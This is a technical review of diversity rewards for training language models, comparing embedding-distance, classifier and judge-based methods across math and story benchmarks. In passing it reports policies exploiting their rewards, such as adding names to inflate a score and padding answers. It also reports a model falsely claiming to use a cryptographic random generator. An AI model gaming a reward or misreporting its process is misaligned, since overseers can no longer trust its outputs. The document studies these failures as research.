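Here aᵢ is a step of the shorter solution, bⱼ is a step of the longer one and d is cosine distance. If the three steps of a short solution are at distances of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.45 from their closest matches, the score is 0.20. Doing the same steps in another order doesn't raise the score. However, a new idea that appears only in the longer solution doesn't raise it either. If the longer solution contains every step of the shorter one and adds another, the score is zero.

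To check the judge, people chose 100 pairs, half with the same method and half with different methods. The judge agreed with them on 78. It recognised 41 of the 50 different pairs but also called 13 of the 50 same-method pairs different. A selection method that only ever chose same-method pairs would therefore score about 26%. If p is the true share of pairs with different methods, the judge should report

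0.82p + 0.26(1 − p)

Solving this for p gives the last column below, which assumes that the judge made errors at the same rates in the main test.

| How the pair was chosen | Judged different | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 27% | 2% |
| Largest distance between full solutions | 40% | 25% |
| By a language model reading all the summaries | 44% | 32% |
| Largest distance between summaries | 48% | 39% |
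| Reasoning Path Divergence | 53% | 48% |

Embedding distance between full solutions finds pairs that use different methods more often than random choice does, but on the corrected figures about three-quarters of the pairs it ranked as most different still used the same method. Reasoning Path Divergence leads it by 13 points in the judge's raw verdicts, and eight of those points come from summarising the solutions first. Much of the problem therefore seems to come from the text surrounding the method, and embedding a summary instead of the full solution would be a fairly simple improvement.

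The exact figures are uncertain. With 100 problems, the gaps between random choice and full-text distance, and between full-text distance and Reasoning Path Divergence, are each only about two standard errors. The judge's error rates come from just 50 pairs of each kind. The summaries may also bias the comparison, because Qwen3-14B writes them for the step-level measure and also sees summaries when it judges the pairs.

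Fewer of the 100 problems may also have had solutions with different methods than the table suggests. Ju and colleagues drew them from a collection of 1,600 problems, and Qwen3-14B classified 58% of that collection as having only one strategy among all their solutions. If that share holds for the sample, even a perfect selector could find different methods in only 42% of the problems, and the judge would give it a score of about 50%. Full-text distance would then have found two solutions with different methods in roughly 60% of the problems that had such a pair. This calculation is rough because the instructions for classifying whole problems differed from those for judging pairs.

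One of their examples shows what full-text distance can miss. The problem asks for the constant term of

(x² + 2x + 1)(x² − 3x − 2) + (x² + 4x + 3)(x² − 2x − 1)

One solution expands everything and collects the terms. The other multiplies only the constants, which gives 1 · (−2) + 3 · (−1) = −5. The embeddings of the two full solutions were 0.015 apart, closer than more than half of the 8,986 pairs in the sample. Most full-text distances fell between 0.00 and 0.04. The pair's Reasoning Path Divergence was 0.259, higher than 87% of pairs. These rankings cover pairs from many problems, but a distance reward compares only responses to the same problem, so a pair that ranks low overall could still be the most distant in its group.

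Ju and colleagues then used the measures to choose training data, which tests them without relying on the judge. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on 100 problems with three solutions each, and measured how often at least one of 16 attempts solved a new problem. On the hardest problems of MATH500, a standard benchmark, the model solved 77.2% after training on randomly chosen data, 77.8% when full-text distance was used to choose the data, and 79.3% when Reasoning Path Divergence was used. Full-text distance did no better than random choice on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, and slightly worse on a third benchmark.

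Even in that experiment, the choice of problems mattered more than the choice of solutions. Training on randomly picked problems, with only the solutions picked by Reasoning Path Divergence, raised the MATH500 result by just 0.2 points over training on fully random data. The experiment therefore gives full-text distance little support, but it doesn't establish that training on different methods caused the improvement.

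### DRA-GRPO's example of diverse solutions

As part of their case for rewarding distance in DRA-GRPO, Chen and colleagues present two correct solutions to the same problem as an example of "profound semantic disparity" that an ordinary reward can't detect. The problem asks for the sum of the first 1,234 terms of the sequence 1, 2, 1, 2, 2, 1, 2, 2, 2, ..., in which each 1 is followed by one more 2 than the previous 1.

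Both solutions divide the sequence into blocks, where the kth block is a 1 followed by k 2s. They work out that n blocks contain (n² + 3n)/2 terms and solve the same quadratic equation to find that 48 complete blocks cover 1,224 terms. Both then add 2,400 for those blocks and 19 for the remaining ten terms to get 2,419. The second solution explains more and checks its arithmetic at the end.

It is unclear how the two solutions differ in presentation, because the main text describes the first as exploratory and the second as systematic, while the figure caption and the appendix reverse these labels. Both solutions contain the interruption "Wait, actually". They would count as the same method under the criteria that Ju and colleagues gave their judge, which disregard notation, the order of calculation and the rigour of a proof.

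Another pair in the appendix is more convincing. The problem asks for the largest remainder that 2015 can leave when divided by a smaller positive integer. One solution tries divisors near 1,008 and gets a remainder of 1,007. The other tries the same numbers, then argues that a divisor m leaves its largest possible remainder, m − 1, only if m divides 2,016, and that the largest such divisor below 2,015 is 1,008. A student could reuse that argument on other problems, so the difference has some value, although trial and error was enough to find the answer.

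Chen and colleagues also found that, for most prompts, the embedding distance between two responses did not correlate significantly with the difference in their rewards. They conclude that the reward misses real diversity. But the same result would appear if distance mainly reflected tone, because a reward for correct answers ignores tone.

### Evidence that distance reflects changes in reasoning

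*Diverse Thinking Schemata Elicit Better Reasoning in Large Language Models* (June 2026) provides better evidence for embeddings. Liang, Yang and colleagues trained a model to mark the points where its reasoning changes course, then measured the embedding distance between the text just before and just after each marker. They did the same at random points in the same responses, and report significantly larger distances at the markers.

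The paper gives the comparison as "0.58 vs. 0.72" without labelling the figures. They would contradict the claim if they followed the order of the sentence, so 0.72 is presumably the figure for the markers.

Liang and colleagues intended this as a test of the markers, assuming that embeddings capture meaning rather than surface form. In a separate check, two people reviewed the markers in 100 responses and judged that 83% marked real changes in reasoning, such as a move from numerical to algebraic work. Because people confirmed most of the markers, the larger distances also suggest that embeddings respond to a change of approach.

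However, the result concerns neighbouring passages in one response, while a distance reward compares whole responses. A change of approach often alters the vocabulary of the next passage, but the embedding of a whole solution averages that change with the restatement of the problem, the routine algebra and the final check. An encoder can therefore register a new approach in a short passage and still place two complete solutions 0.015 apart.

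Forcing a different first token can also raise the measured diversity of responses. Kim and No (2026), in *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, made a model begin its solutions with unusual tokens, then measured the semantic diversity of the text after the first token. Even when every response began with the model's 20th most likely first token, the remaining text was more diverse than under normal sampling. Spreading responses across the top 20 first tokens raised diversity further.

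Accuracy on the grade-school problems barely changed, from 87.7% with the most likely opener to 85.4% with the 20th. An opener such as "Convert" might lead to a different first step or only to a different explanation of the usual one, and the diversity score doesn't distinguish between the two. Reinforcement learning with varied openers raised the chance of solving a problem within eight attempts, so at least some of the variety was probably useful.

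### What swapping the encoder shows

If a distance reward depended on a quirk of one encoder, replacing the encoder should remove the benefit. Chen and colleagues tried replacing it with two general-purpose encoders. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks. Dr. GRPO is a version of GRPO that omits the division by the standard deviation.

| Training method | No distance reward | jina encoder | nomic encoder |
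|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 54.8% | 56.7% | 56.3% |
| Dr. GRPO | 56.0% | 58.2% | 57.6% |

Accuracy still improves with the other encoder, so the gain is less likely to come from a quirk of one encoder. But the experiment measured accuracy on the first attempt, which can improve without the policy using more methods, so it does not establish Chen and colleagues' conclusion that the method captures semantic diversity whichever encoder it uses. The two encoders could also share a sensitivity to tone, since developers train general-purpose encoders in similar ways.

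Replacing the embedding model with a style encoder would be more informative. If the gain stayed the same, differences in method would probably not explain it. Another control would shuffle the distances among the correct responses, which keeps the size of the reward but removes its connection to the text.

General-purpose encoders can also give opposite results about whether training made a model's answers more varied. *CREATIVEINSTRUCT* (Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2026) measured the variety of stories with two encoders before and after training models to write more creatively. For Qwen3-8B, average distance fell from 0.399 to 0.369 with all-MiniLM, the encoder family that MoDA uses, but rose from 0.344 to 0.351 with a Qwen encoder.

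### A structural measure for stories

To measure variety in plot, Sahu and colleagues developed LLM Graph Edit Distance (LLM-GED). A language model represents each story as a graph whose nodes are characters, places, objects and events. The edges record who does what, what causes what and which event comes next. Abstract labels replace names, and synonyms count as the same event. The distance between stories A and B is

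(smallest number of edits that turns graph A into graph B) / (size of the larger graph)

where an edit inserts, deletes or relabels a node or an edge, and a graph's size is its total number of nodes and edges. The paper gives small examples. "He entered the room. He saw the body. He ran away" and a paraphrase with a chamber and a corpse are at distance 0. Moving Alice's breakfast from before she leaves the house to afterwards gives 0.45. Reversing "The dog chased the cat" gives 0.25, although the two sentences contain exactly the same words.

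The language model estimates the number of edits rather than calculating it. Sahu and colleagues compared these estimates with calculated edit distances on 50 stories and found nearly the same average. This is a weak check, because large overestimates and underestimates on individual pairs could cancel out in the average.

The researchers also tested LLM-GED on 100 pairs of stories at each of four levels of difference: identical stories, stories with half the words replaced by synonyms, stories with the events reversed, and unrelated stories. LLM-GED had a correlation of 0.889 with this order, compared with 0.852 for cosine distance with all-MiniLM and 0.698 with the Qwen encoder. The lead over all-MiniLM is small, and the researchers chose the order themselves. They ranked a reversed plot as a bigger change than new vocabulary, and they built the same assumption into LLM-GED. The test therefore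 confirms that LLM-GED follows their definition of difference, but it doesn't show that readers share that definition.

Its results still show that embedding distance can rise while plots become more alike. One comparison model was a version of Qwen3-32B trained on text that mixed the output of a pretrained model and an instruction-tuned one. Its stories were much further apart by cosine distance than those of the standard instruction-tuned version (0.391 versus 0.253 with all-MiniLM, and 0.376 versus 0.206 with the Qwen encoder). But their structural distance was lower (0.376 versus 0.466), and so was their quality score (5.76 versus 7.39 out of 10). A reward for embedding distance would therefore have favoured the stories with more repetitive plots and worse writing.

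The paper's results contain 15 comparisons between a modified system and the corresponding instruction-tuned model. In nine of them, the cosine distances from both encoders changed in the same direction as the LLM-GED score. In five, both distances changed in the opposite direction to LLM-GED, and in the last, the two encoders gave conflicting results. Cosine distance therefore doesn't reliably track changes in plot, at least as LLM-GED measures them.

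LLM-GED also misses some differences between stories. Because it replaces places and names with abstract labels, a robbery in Paris and a robbery on Mars with the same sequence of events would have a distance close to zero, even though someone who asked for varied settings would count them as different. A plot measure is therefore more useful alongside an encoder than as a replacement for one.

Readers seemed to notice less change in diversity than two distance measures showed. Training Llama-3.1-8B with CreativeInstruct raised the cosine distance between all-MiniLM embeddings from 0.309 to 0.458 and structural distance from 0.366 to 0.545. In a separate test with five-sentence stories, three annotators judged the trained model's set more diverse in 57.4% of comparisons, a result the paper doesn't mark as significant, and more creative in 70.3%. They agreed only moderately about diversity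 on the prompts all three rated, perhaps because some focused on wording and others on plot.

### Training on a distance and then reporting it

If a policy earns reward for embedding distance, a rise in that distance shows that training optimised its target, but not that the answers became more different in a way that anyone wanted. Suppose an encoder's distance is 0.4 times the difference in content plus 0.6 times the difference in style, each on a scale from 0 to 1. If the difference in content stays at 0.3 while the difference in style rises from 0.2 to 0.7, the distance more than doubles, from 0.24 to 0.54.

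Evaluating with another encoder helps only partly. If that encoder weights content at 0.6 and style at 0.4, the measured distance still rises from 0.26 to 0.46, although the content hasn't changed. Albalak and colleagues evaluate with an encoder from a different family, which can expose exploits that work on only one encoder, but not a change that affects the distances measured by both.

Replacing embeddings with a more sophisticated measure is still circular if the same measure is used for both training and evaluation. Ju and colleagues trained a model on solutions selected using Reasoning Path Divergence, then used the same measure for part of their evidence that its output had become more varied. On problems that the model solved in two to 12 of 16 attempts, the score was 15.80, compared with 15.57 after training on randomly selected solutions. On easier problems it was lower, at 12.62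 to 14.00. The chance of solving a problem within several attempts is better evidence, because a change of tone alone can't raise it.

Counting recognisably different answers also works for some prompts. In the DQO paper's city experiment, distance rewards made the model name more cities, and that count doesn't depend on the encoder. Shypula and colleagues test whether programs return different outputs, so renaming variables is unlikely to make two programs count as different. Essays and advice can't be counted this simply, so readers or a trained equivalence classifier must decide whether two responses give the same answer.

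People should check such a judgement on responses of the same kind and length before relying on it. They should also compare responses of similar quality, since an encoder can rate incoherent text as diverse while a judge rates it as repetitive. For a distance reward, the most useful check would come before training, when a team could sample groups of responses from the initial policy, ask people which response in each group differs most in content or method, and measure how often that response also has the greatest embedding distance.

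## Replacing distance with a judgement of whether two answers are the same

A team can train a model on people's judgements of whether two answers are the same and use its output to set the reward, rather than using those judgements to check an encoder's distances. Darling (Li et al., 2025) is the main example. It uses a classifier to predict whether two responses are the same answer, and a response gets a higher reward when fewer others in its group are equivalent to it. This avoids the geometric problems of cosine distance, but it makes the reward depend on someone's definition of "the same".

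### Where the judgement comes from

Darling's labels come from NoveltyBench, for which Zhang and colleagues labelled 1,100 pairs of responses themselves, judging whether someone who had read one response would gain much from the other. Two stories with the same plot and different character names count as the same answer. Zhang and colleagues also tried ready-made similarity scores, including BERTScore, which compares the embeddings of individual words, and found that these diverged from the human labels.

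Li and colleagues then trained a classifier on 1,000 of the pairs. It agreed with the human label on 79 of the remaining 100, but with so few test pairs, the true rate could plausibly be from about 71% to 87%. This classifier accepted only 512 tokens, so they trained another on the same labels with a limit of 8,192, which reached 78%. GPT-4o and o1-mini did worse when prompted to make the same judgement.

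An encoder turns each response into a vector separately. Darling's classifier takes both responses together, so it can compare them phrase by phrase and should be less likely to miss a single "don't". But its input leaves out the prompt, and whether two answers are the same can depend on the question. Two replies that recommend the same wallet shop for different reasons give the same answer to "Which shop should I try?" but different answers to "What should I look for in a wallet shop?"

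### From pairs to a reward

The paper's worked example has four responses to a request for a short joke about programming. Two of them play on the double meaning of "bug", and the other two each make a different joke. Darling puts equivalent responses in one cluster and gives each response the score

(number of other responses outside its cluster) / (G − 1)

where G is the size of the group. Each bug joke differs from two of its three peers and scores 2/3. Each of the others differs from all three and scores 3/3. (The formula as printed sets the distance to 1 for equivalent responses, which would reward repetition, but the example makes the intention clear.) Darling multiplies this score by the quality reward. If all four jokes have a quality of 1, the mean reward is 0.83, so the bug jokes get advantages of −0.17 and the other two get 0.17.

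Darling's score is the mean distance from earlier sections, except that each distance is either 0 or 1. Using only these two values removes the two-cluster weakness. In the group with two copies of X, two copies of Y and a single Z between them, mean cosine distance made Z less likely, whereas Darling gives Z a score of 1 and each of the others 0.75. A policy that gives m different answers equally often has an expected score of 1 − 1/m, so giving ten answers scores higher than giving two, however close together their embeddings are.

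Grouping answers into clusters requires a rule for when the classifier's judgements conflict. Suppose three replies recommend Bellroy, Fossil, and "Bellroy or Fossil". A classifier might match the third reply to each of the first two without matching the first two to each other. Zhang and colleagues compare each new response with one randomly chosen member of every existing cluster and add it to the first cluster that matches, so these replies can form one cluster or two, depending on order and chance. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) describes a looser rule, which accepts a match with any member. That method uses the clusters for nearly the opposite purpose, treating a large cluster as a sign of confidence.

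Random errors do limited damage, even when the classifier is wrong about one pair in five. In the group of six river metaphors and two thief metaphors, a river response scores 0.29 and a thief response 0.86 if every verdict is correct. If 21% of the verdicts are wrong at random and the score counts them directly, the expected scores are 0.38 and 0.71, so the rarer answer still scores higher. Systematic errors are more dangerous because a policy can learn to produce whatever feature triggers them.

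### Results on Llama models

The table adds a larger model and two methods to the earlier comparison of GRPO and Darling. The methods are DivPO and a version of GRPO that gives a higher reward to responses the policy was unlikely to produce. The win rates are again based on GPT-4o's judgments and corrected for length.

| Model | Training | Win rate | Different answers out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
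| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 31.9% | 5.28 |
| | GRPO | 48.7% | 2.08 |
| | GRPO, unlikely responses favoured | 45.6% | 3.53 |
| | DivPO | 43.5% | 4.34 |
| | Darling | 55.2% | 5.49 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | None | 44.6% | 2.95 |
| | GRPO | 73.3% | 2.31 |
| | GRPO, unlikely responses favoured | 69.5% | 3.15 |
| | Darling | 80.4% | 4.26 |

The smaller model kept its original variety, and the larger one finished with 44% more distinct answers than it had at the start. Darling improved both variety and win rate over GRPO, while the other two methods improved variety but lowered the win rate. Part of Darling's gain in win rate comes from dropping the division by the standard deviation, as explained in an earlier section.

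The counts of different answers somewhat overstate Darling's diversity, because they come from NoveltyBench's classifier, which was trained on the same human labels as the classifier in the reward. If both classifiers make the same errors, training can exploit those errors to raise the counts without making the answers more diverse.

Readers can roughly check for variety without a classifier by comparing the paper's sample outputs. Before training with Darling, the 70B model gave the same answer all four times when asked for one wallet shop, a number between 1 and 100, or a random animal. After training, it gave three different answers in four tries for each request, counting only the shop, number or animal named. The researchers chose these examples, but they show a real increase in variety.

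In the same outputs, the user who wanted a shop had asked for a single suggestion without reasons, but Darling's model added several lines of them every time. It recommended Bellroy twice, and Li and colleagues count those two replies as meaningfully distinct because the reasons differ. When asked for a number, the model attributed its choice to a cryptographic random number generator in three of the four replies, though nothing in the setup gave it one. The classifier and the reward model could each have encouraged this padding, but it is unclear which did.

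### Retraining an encoder for mathematics

The NoveltyBench labels cover only open-ended prompts, so Li and colleagues needed a different classifier for mathematics. They collected solutions from eight models and had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct label pairs of solutions by whether the two used different strategies. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-Embedding-4B, a general-purpose encoder, on these labels. The fine-tuned model matched Llama's labels on 89% of 200 held-out examples.

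That figure measures agreement with another language model, not with people. The labeller also had instructions to call two solutions different if they shared an approach but differed in crucial intermediate steps. This is a looser standard of difference than the one Ju and colleagues gave their judge, so a policy can earn this reward without finding a new method.

Accuracy still improved over GRPO. Across four competition benchmarks, the average chance of solving a problem on the first attempt (pass@1) rose by 3.51 percentage points for a 4-billion-parameter model. For a 14-billion-parameter model, the paper reports a rise of 1.90 points, but its results for the individual benchmarks give an average rise of 3.90. The average chance of solving a problem at least once in 128 attempts (pass@128) rose by 7.62 points for the smaller model and 10.16 for the larger one. Three of the benchmarks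 have only 30 problems each, so the largest gain, 16 points on one of them, amounts to about five more problems solved.

The experiment also shows that a team unhappy with its encoder can retrain it on labelled pairs to recognise which differences matter for a particular task. Li and colleagues use the retrained encoder for yes-or-no judgements, but it could also supply a graded distance for any of the formulas in earlier sections.

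The Darling paper did not test plain embedding distance. Its ablation replaced the classifier with a count of unshared four-word sequences, which the policy exploited on mathematics problems. That failure is not evidence against cosine distance. Albalak and colleagues later compared Darling with a distance reward on Qwen3-8B. As the next section describes, the distance reward produced a much larger number of distinct clusters, while Darling produced higher quality.

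### Sorting solutions by strategy

A general language model can also sort the answers, which avoids training a classifier. In *Rewarding the Rare* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a judge model receives a problem with all eight solutions at once and sorts them by overall strategy. The paper illustrates the aim with x² − 5x + 6 = 0. Two solutions might both use the quadratic formula, one writing out the arithmetic and the other skipping it. An encoder could place them far apart, but the judge should group them together and put a solution that factors the left side into (x − 2)(x − 3) in a different group.

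Once the solutions are in clusters, the reward still needs a rule for how quickly it falls as a cluster grows. Darling's falls slowly. Hu and colleagues divide each response's advantage by the size of its cluster, or by a power of that size if they want a weaker effect. Orney, Hamid and colleagues (2026), in *Poly-EPO*, test a bonus that falls faster still. In a group of eight:

| Responses in the cluster | Darling's score | Weight in *Rewarding the Rare* | Bonus tested in *Poly-EPO* |
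|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.00 |

Dividing each solution's advantage by the size of its cluster can give every correct method the same total advantage, which DRA-GRPO's sum of cosines only approximates. Suppose six correct solutions use the formula, one correct solution factors, and one attempt fails. Each correct solution has a GRPO advantage of 0.38. If the failed attempt has its own cluster, each formula solution keeps 0.06 and the factoring solution keeps 0.38, so the total for each method is 0.38.

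The weight also applies to failures. If the failed attempt used the formula, it joins a cluster of seven and its advantage shrinks from −2.65 to −0.38. If it used a method of its own, its advantage stays at −2.65. This has the odd effect of penalizing a failed attempt at an unusual method seven times as heavily as a failed attempt at the usual one. When all eight solutions are correct, every advantage is zero before and after the division, so the weight doesn't favor the rare method.

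Orney and colleagues instead let a failed but unusual attempt earn a positive advantage. To score a set of responses, they multiply the share that are correct by the number of different methods used, then divide by the size of the set. Each response's advantage is the average score of the sets that contain it, minus the average score of all the sets. Suppose three of four solutions are correct and use the same method, while the fourth tries another method and fails. With sets of three, the failed attempt gets an advantage of 0.03 and each correct solution gets −0.01. So once most attempts succeed, this advantage rewards the policy for trying another method, even if that method doesn't work yet.

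In their experiments, the scoring rule mattered as much as the judge. The set score and the bonus in the table both used the same judge's clusters. During training, the number of strategies among correct solutions climbed steadily with the set score, stayed roughly flat with the bonus, and fell after about 200 steps with plain GRPO. The same judge counted the strategies, so the rise is partly what training optimised, but the model trained with the set score also gained more from repeated attempts at new problems.

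Hu and colleagues checked the model's answers against human solutions. For 20 competition problems, they compiled lists of known methods from textbooks and other sources, then looked for each method among 32 attempts by the model. The trained model covered more methods than the untrained one on four problems and the same number on the other 16. They don't give the same count for plain GRPO, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the clusters.

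### Rewarding named attributes of a story

An equivalence judgement gives a single verdict on whether two answers are the same. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (Solati Dehkordi and Lampos, 2026) instead rewards variety in four attributes that a reader could identify: genre, style, tone and named entities, which include the main characters. A language model assigns each story one of nine genres, one of three styles (descriptive, action-focused or heavy on dialogue) and one of three tones (humorous, sombre or neutral), and lists its named entities. For genre, style and tone, the model agreed with human labels about as often as people agreed with one another (85.4% and 84.8%, respectively).

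They keep general diversity metrics, such as embedding distance, out of the reward because a policy can exploit them and because they often miss qualities such as style and narrative variation. This also lets the metrics serve as an independent check. Embedding distance, converted to the scale used here, rose from 0.25 to 0.45 during training even though it was not part of the reward. Stories that people wrote for the same prompts averaged 0.59.

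The reward for the three categories favours an even spread. With ten stories and three tones, the ideal split is four, three and three, and a story earns less the further its tone's count is from three or four. If eight stories are sombre, one is humorous and one is neutral, each sombre story earns 0.33 and each of the others 0.67. But if five are sombre, four humorous and one neutral, the sombre stories earn 0.83 and the neutral one earns 0.67, so the rarest tone gets the lowest reward. In practice, the reward worked well enough when one tone dominated. The average group of ten stories from Llama-3.1-8B covered 60% of the tones before training and 83% after.

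Solati Dehkordi and Lampos also tested replacing their attribute reward with pairwise cosine distance, a comparison missing from the Darling paper. The figures below all run from 0 to 1, and the distances are again converted to the usual scale.

| Llama-3.1-8B | Attribute variety | Embedding distance | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.378 | 0.25 | 0.922 |
| Trained on cosine distance | 0.486 | 0.46 | 0.959 |
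| Trained on attributes | 0.705 | 0.45 | 0.990 |

Training on attributes achieved almost the same embedding distance as training on distance directly, and far more variety in the attributes. Under the distance reward, variety in style fell below its starting level. Comparing attribute variety favours the method trained on attributes, but the near-tie in embedding distance is striking because the distance reward had the advantage on that measure.

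Human raters also found the attribute method's stories the most diverse, though the comparison was between whole systems. Three people rated sets of five stories for diversity from 1 to 5, and the attribute method scored 3.87, DQO 2.82 and the deviation-weighted method of Chung and colleagues 2.95. The attribute method included extra pretraining on 18 million tokens of fiction, which alone raised attribute variety to 0.570. Almost none of the stories from Chung and colleagues' method counted as complete, so their poor quality may have lowered their diversity rating too.

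### The costs of a verdict

A yes-or-no verdict doesn't measure how different two answers are. A joke that is only just outside the "bug" cluster scores the same as one on an entirely new theme, and one changed verdict can move a response from the lower score to the higher. If a group contains eight long stories and the classifier labels them all different, every story scores 1 and the reward no longer encourages variety, although a distance would still rank them. Averaging the classifier's probabilities instead of its verdicts would restore some gradation.

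Comparing pairs also takes more computation. A group of eight answers needs eight embeddings but has up to 28 pairs to classify. Having a language model read every solution takes even more computation, and Hu and colleagues used a 72-billion-parameter judge to train a 7-billion-parameter policy.

The labels fix one definition of "the same", which may not suit the next task. Zhang and colleagues' rule treats a story with new character names as a repeat, whereas Solati Dehkordi and Lampos reward new names. Both choices are reasonable, but a classifier trained for one would work against the other. Attributes such as genre and tone are narrower still, since they are of little use to someone who wants advice. Labels from one set of models may also fit another model's answers poorly. That might be why Darling barely raised the number of distinct clusters in Albalak and colleagues' test, though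 they didn't isolate the cause.

A judgement can also be exploited. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos first based the reward on the average share of other stories in which each name appeared. The policy could raise its reward by adding new names, which lowered the average without removing any repeated ones, and it went from 28 different names per group of ten stories to 62. Capping how many names could count brought that figure down to 26 and left 1.5 repeated names per group, compared with 2.8 without the cap and 4.7 before training.

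## Results on open-ended writing and advice

Stories and advice can't be checked against a correct answer, so studies of open-ended prompts have to measure variety and quality separately, and neither measure is fully reliable. On the available evidence, a distance reward makes a model give more answers that differ in substance. In the most informative test, the number of such answers roughly doubled and quality fell slightly. A stronger distance reward in the same test reduced quality far more and didn't increase the number of different answers any further.

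### Matching the variety of human stories

Chung and colleagues tested their deviation-weighted preference training on fiction, using open models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. The weighting made stories more varied than ordinary preference training did, with little loss of quality. Stories from their best 8-billion-parameter model were as diverse as the human-written ones in their dataset and similar in quality to those from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. They also report a human evaluation that supports the approach.

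Human stories are a demanding standard because different people wrote the stories for each prompt. But matching them on embedding distance doesn't mean matching them in plot or theme. The method also did much worse when Solati Dehkordi and Lampos used it as a baseline in their experiments.

### DQO against simpler ways of adding variety

Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues tested DQO, the determinant method, on the Dolly instructions with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Their main baseline was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trained on the quality reward alone. PPO is an older relative of GRPO that uses a second trained network instead of a group average to judge whether a response did better than expected. They also tried two methods that don't use embeddings, an entropy bonus and a method that gives extra reward to good responses the policy was unlikely to produce.

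| Training | Distinct four-word sequences | Quality of one answer | Best quality in ten answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, quality only | 64% | 5.65 | 8.39 |
| Unlikely responses favoured | 70% | 5.86 | 8.50 |
| Entropy bonus | 75% | 4.71 | 7.70 |
| DQO, diversity weight 1 | 69% | 5.92 | 8.74 |
| DQO, diversity weight 2 | 82% | 5.42 | 8.69 |

The entropy bonus produced more varied wording than DQO did at DQO's default weight, but it greatly reduced quality. In a fairer comparison, with DQO's weight doubled, DQO had a higher share of distinct four-word sequences than the entropy bonus, and its quality was 0.71 points higher. The team took the strength of the entropy bonus from a paper on reasoning and did not retune it for everyday instructions, so a better setting might narrow the gap.

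Favouring unlikely responses came much closer to DQO. Its word-based diversity was within a percentage point or two of DQO's, and the quality of a single answer was only 0.06 lower. On this task, then, the embeddings added little to what the policy's own probabilities could provide. Favouring unlikely responses did less well on the grade-school mathematics problems in the same paper.

At the lower weight, DQO's average answer scored 0.27 higher than PPO's and its best answer in ten scored 0.35 higher, so most of the gain came from better answers overall and little from the extra spread. At the higher weight, DQO's average answer scored 0.23 lower than PPO's but its best of ten scored 0.30 higher, so that gain did come from spread. A user who reads only one answer would prefer the lower weight.

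All these quality scores come from the same reward model used in training, so they could include gains that a reader wouldn't see as improvements. The diversity figures in the table measure only differences in wording.

### How people and a language model judged DQO's variety

To measure diversity in more than wording, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini a file of responses from each model and asked it to score both files for diversity. The reward-only model scored 0.4 and DQO scored 0.8 on all three tasks, which were instructions, summaries and short stories.

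The judge's explanations show that these scores reflect both content and presentation. For the instructions, the judge credited DQO with "markdown-like formatting", lists, humour and differing levels of detail. For the stories, it credited DQO with new characters and professions, while many of the reward-only model's stories began with an older woman pausing. It also noted that DQO's stories shared a premise, a retired person looking back on the past, so DQO varied the characters more than the kind of story.

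The team then ran a small human study with 18 prompts, five each from the instruction, story and mathematics tasks and three from summarisation. For each prompt, participants saw four responses from DQO and four from the reward-only model, in random order, and rated which set was more diverse on a scale from 0 to 1. A score above 0.5 favoured DQO.

DQO scored above 0.5 on 17 of the 18 prompts and exactly 0.5 on the other, averaging 0.66, which is a consistent but moderate preference. The paper doesn't report how many people took part or which score belongs to which task, so the five mathematics prompts can't be separated from the open-ended ones. Participants also judged diversity as a whole, so differences in format could have influenced them as much as differences in ideas.

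The 18 pairs of human and language model scores that Chen and colleagues print have a correlation of about 0.41, although the paper describes them as highly correlated. A correlation this weak can't be reliably distinguished from zero in such a small sample. Both sets of scores favored DQO overall, but they often differed on where it had helped most. On one prompt, the language model scored DQO 0.80 and people scored it 0.51.

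### A test that counted different answers

The most informative comparison comes from Albalak and colleagues, who trained Qwen3-8B with several diversity rewards. Their distance-reward model was trained with Diversified GRPO (DGRPO), the online version of Chung and colleagues' method, which multiplies quality by mean distance. They then sampled 64 answers from each trained model for each of NoveltyBench's 100 prompts.

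The evaluation used measures that training hadn't optimised directly. Diversity is the average cosine distance between answers, multiplied by 100, using an encoder from a different family. Distinct clusters come from NoveltyBench's equivalence classifier, which DGRPO's reward did not use. A much larger language model scored quality out of 100. Creative priming, the method the paper introduces, and the filtered counts in the last column are explained below.

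| Training | Diversity | Distinct clusters | Quality | Clusters after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.3 | 18.1 | 90.5 | – |
| DGRPO | 26.0 | 37.1 | 87.5 | 6.0 |
| Darling | 11.7 | 20.5 | 93.6 | 1.8 |
| Creative priming | 31.2 | 39.5 | 88.2 | 16.1 |
| DGRPO with deviation | 34.0 | 33.4 | 77.3 | 7.6 |
| Darling with deviation | 18.0 | 28.1 | 88.4 | 16.4 |
| Creative priming with deviation | 33.4 | 45.3 | 85.7 | 22.8 |

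DGRPO more than doubled the average distance and doubled the number of distinct clusters, from 18.1 to 37.1, while quality fell by three points. The margins of error on the two cluster counts are about 3.5 each, so the increase is far too large to be due to the benchmark's choice of prompts. Because the classifier treats a paraphrase as a repeat, the increase is good evidence that a distance reward can produce different answers and not just different wording.

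The comparison doesn't show how much homogenisation the distance reward prevented, because it doesn't include a model trained with GRPO on quality alone. DGRPO started from Qwen3-8B, which its developer had already post-trained, and increased the variety of its answers. That is a harder task in one way, but the result can't be compared with the losses that Li and colleagues measured under plain GRPO.

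### Why Darling's count stayed low

Darling rewards exactly what the cluster count measures, yet its count rose only from 18.1 to 20.5. Training length doesn't explain this. Albalak and colleagues trained Darling for ten epochs (passes through the training prompts), as in the original Darling paper, and DGRPO for two. Darling's count was 19.3 after two epochs and peaked at 26.5 after four, still well below 37.1, before declining.

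Other differences make it hard to attribute the whole gap to embedding distance. DGRPO and Darling also use different quality terms, although Albalak and colleagues describe them as differing only in how they measure diversity. DGRPO passes the reward model's score through a logistic gate, so a response gains almost nothing from further quality once it is well above the threshold. Darling multiplies by the raw score, which has no upper limit, so it keeps rewarding improvement. That difference alone would push Darling towards quality and DGRPO towards variety, which matches the results.

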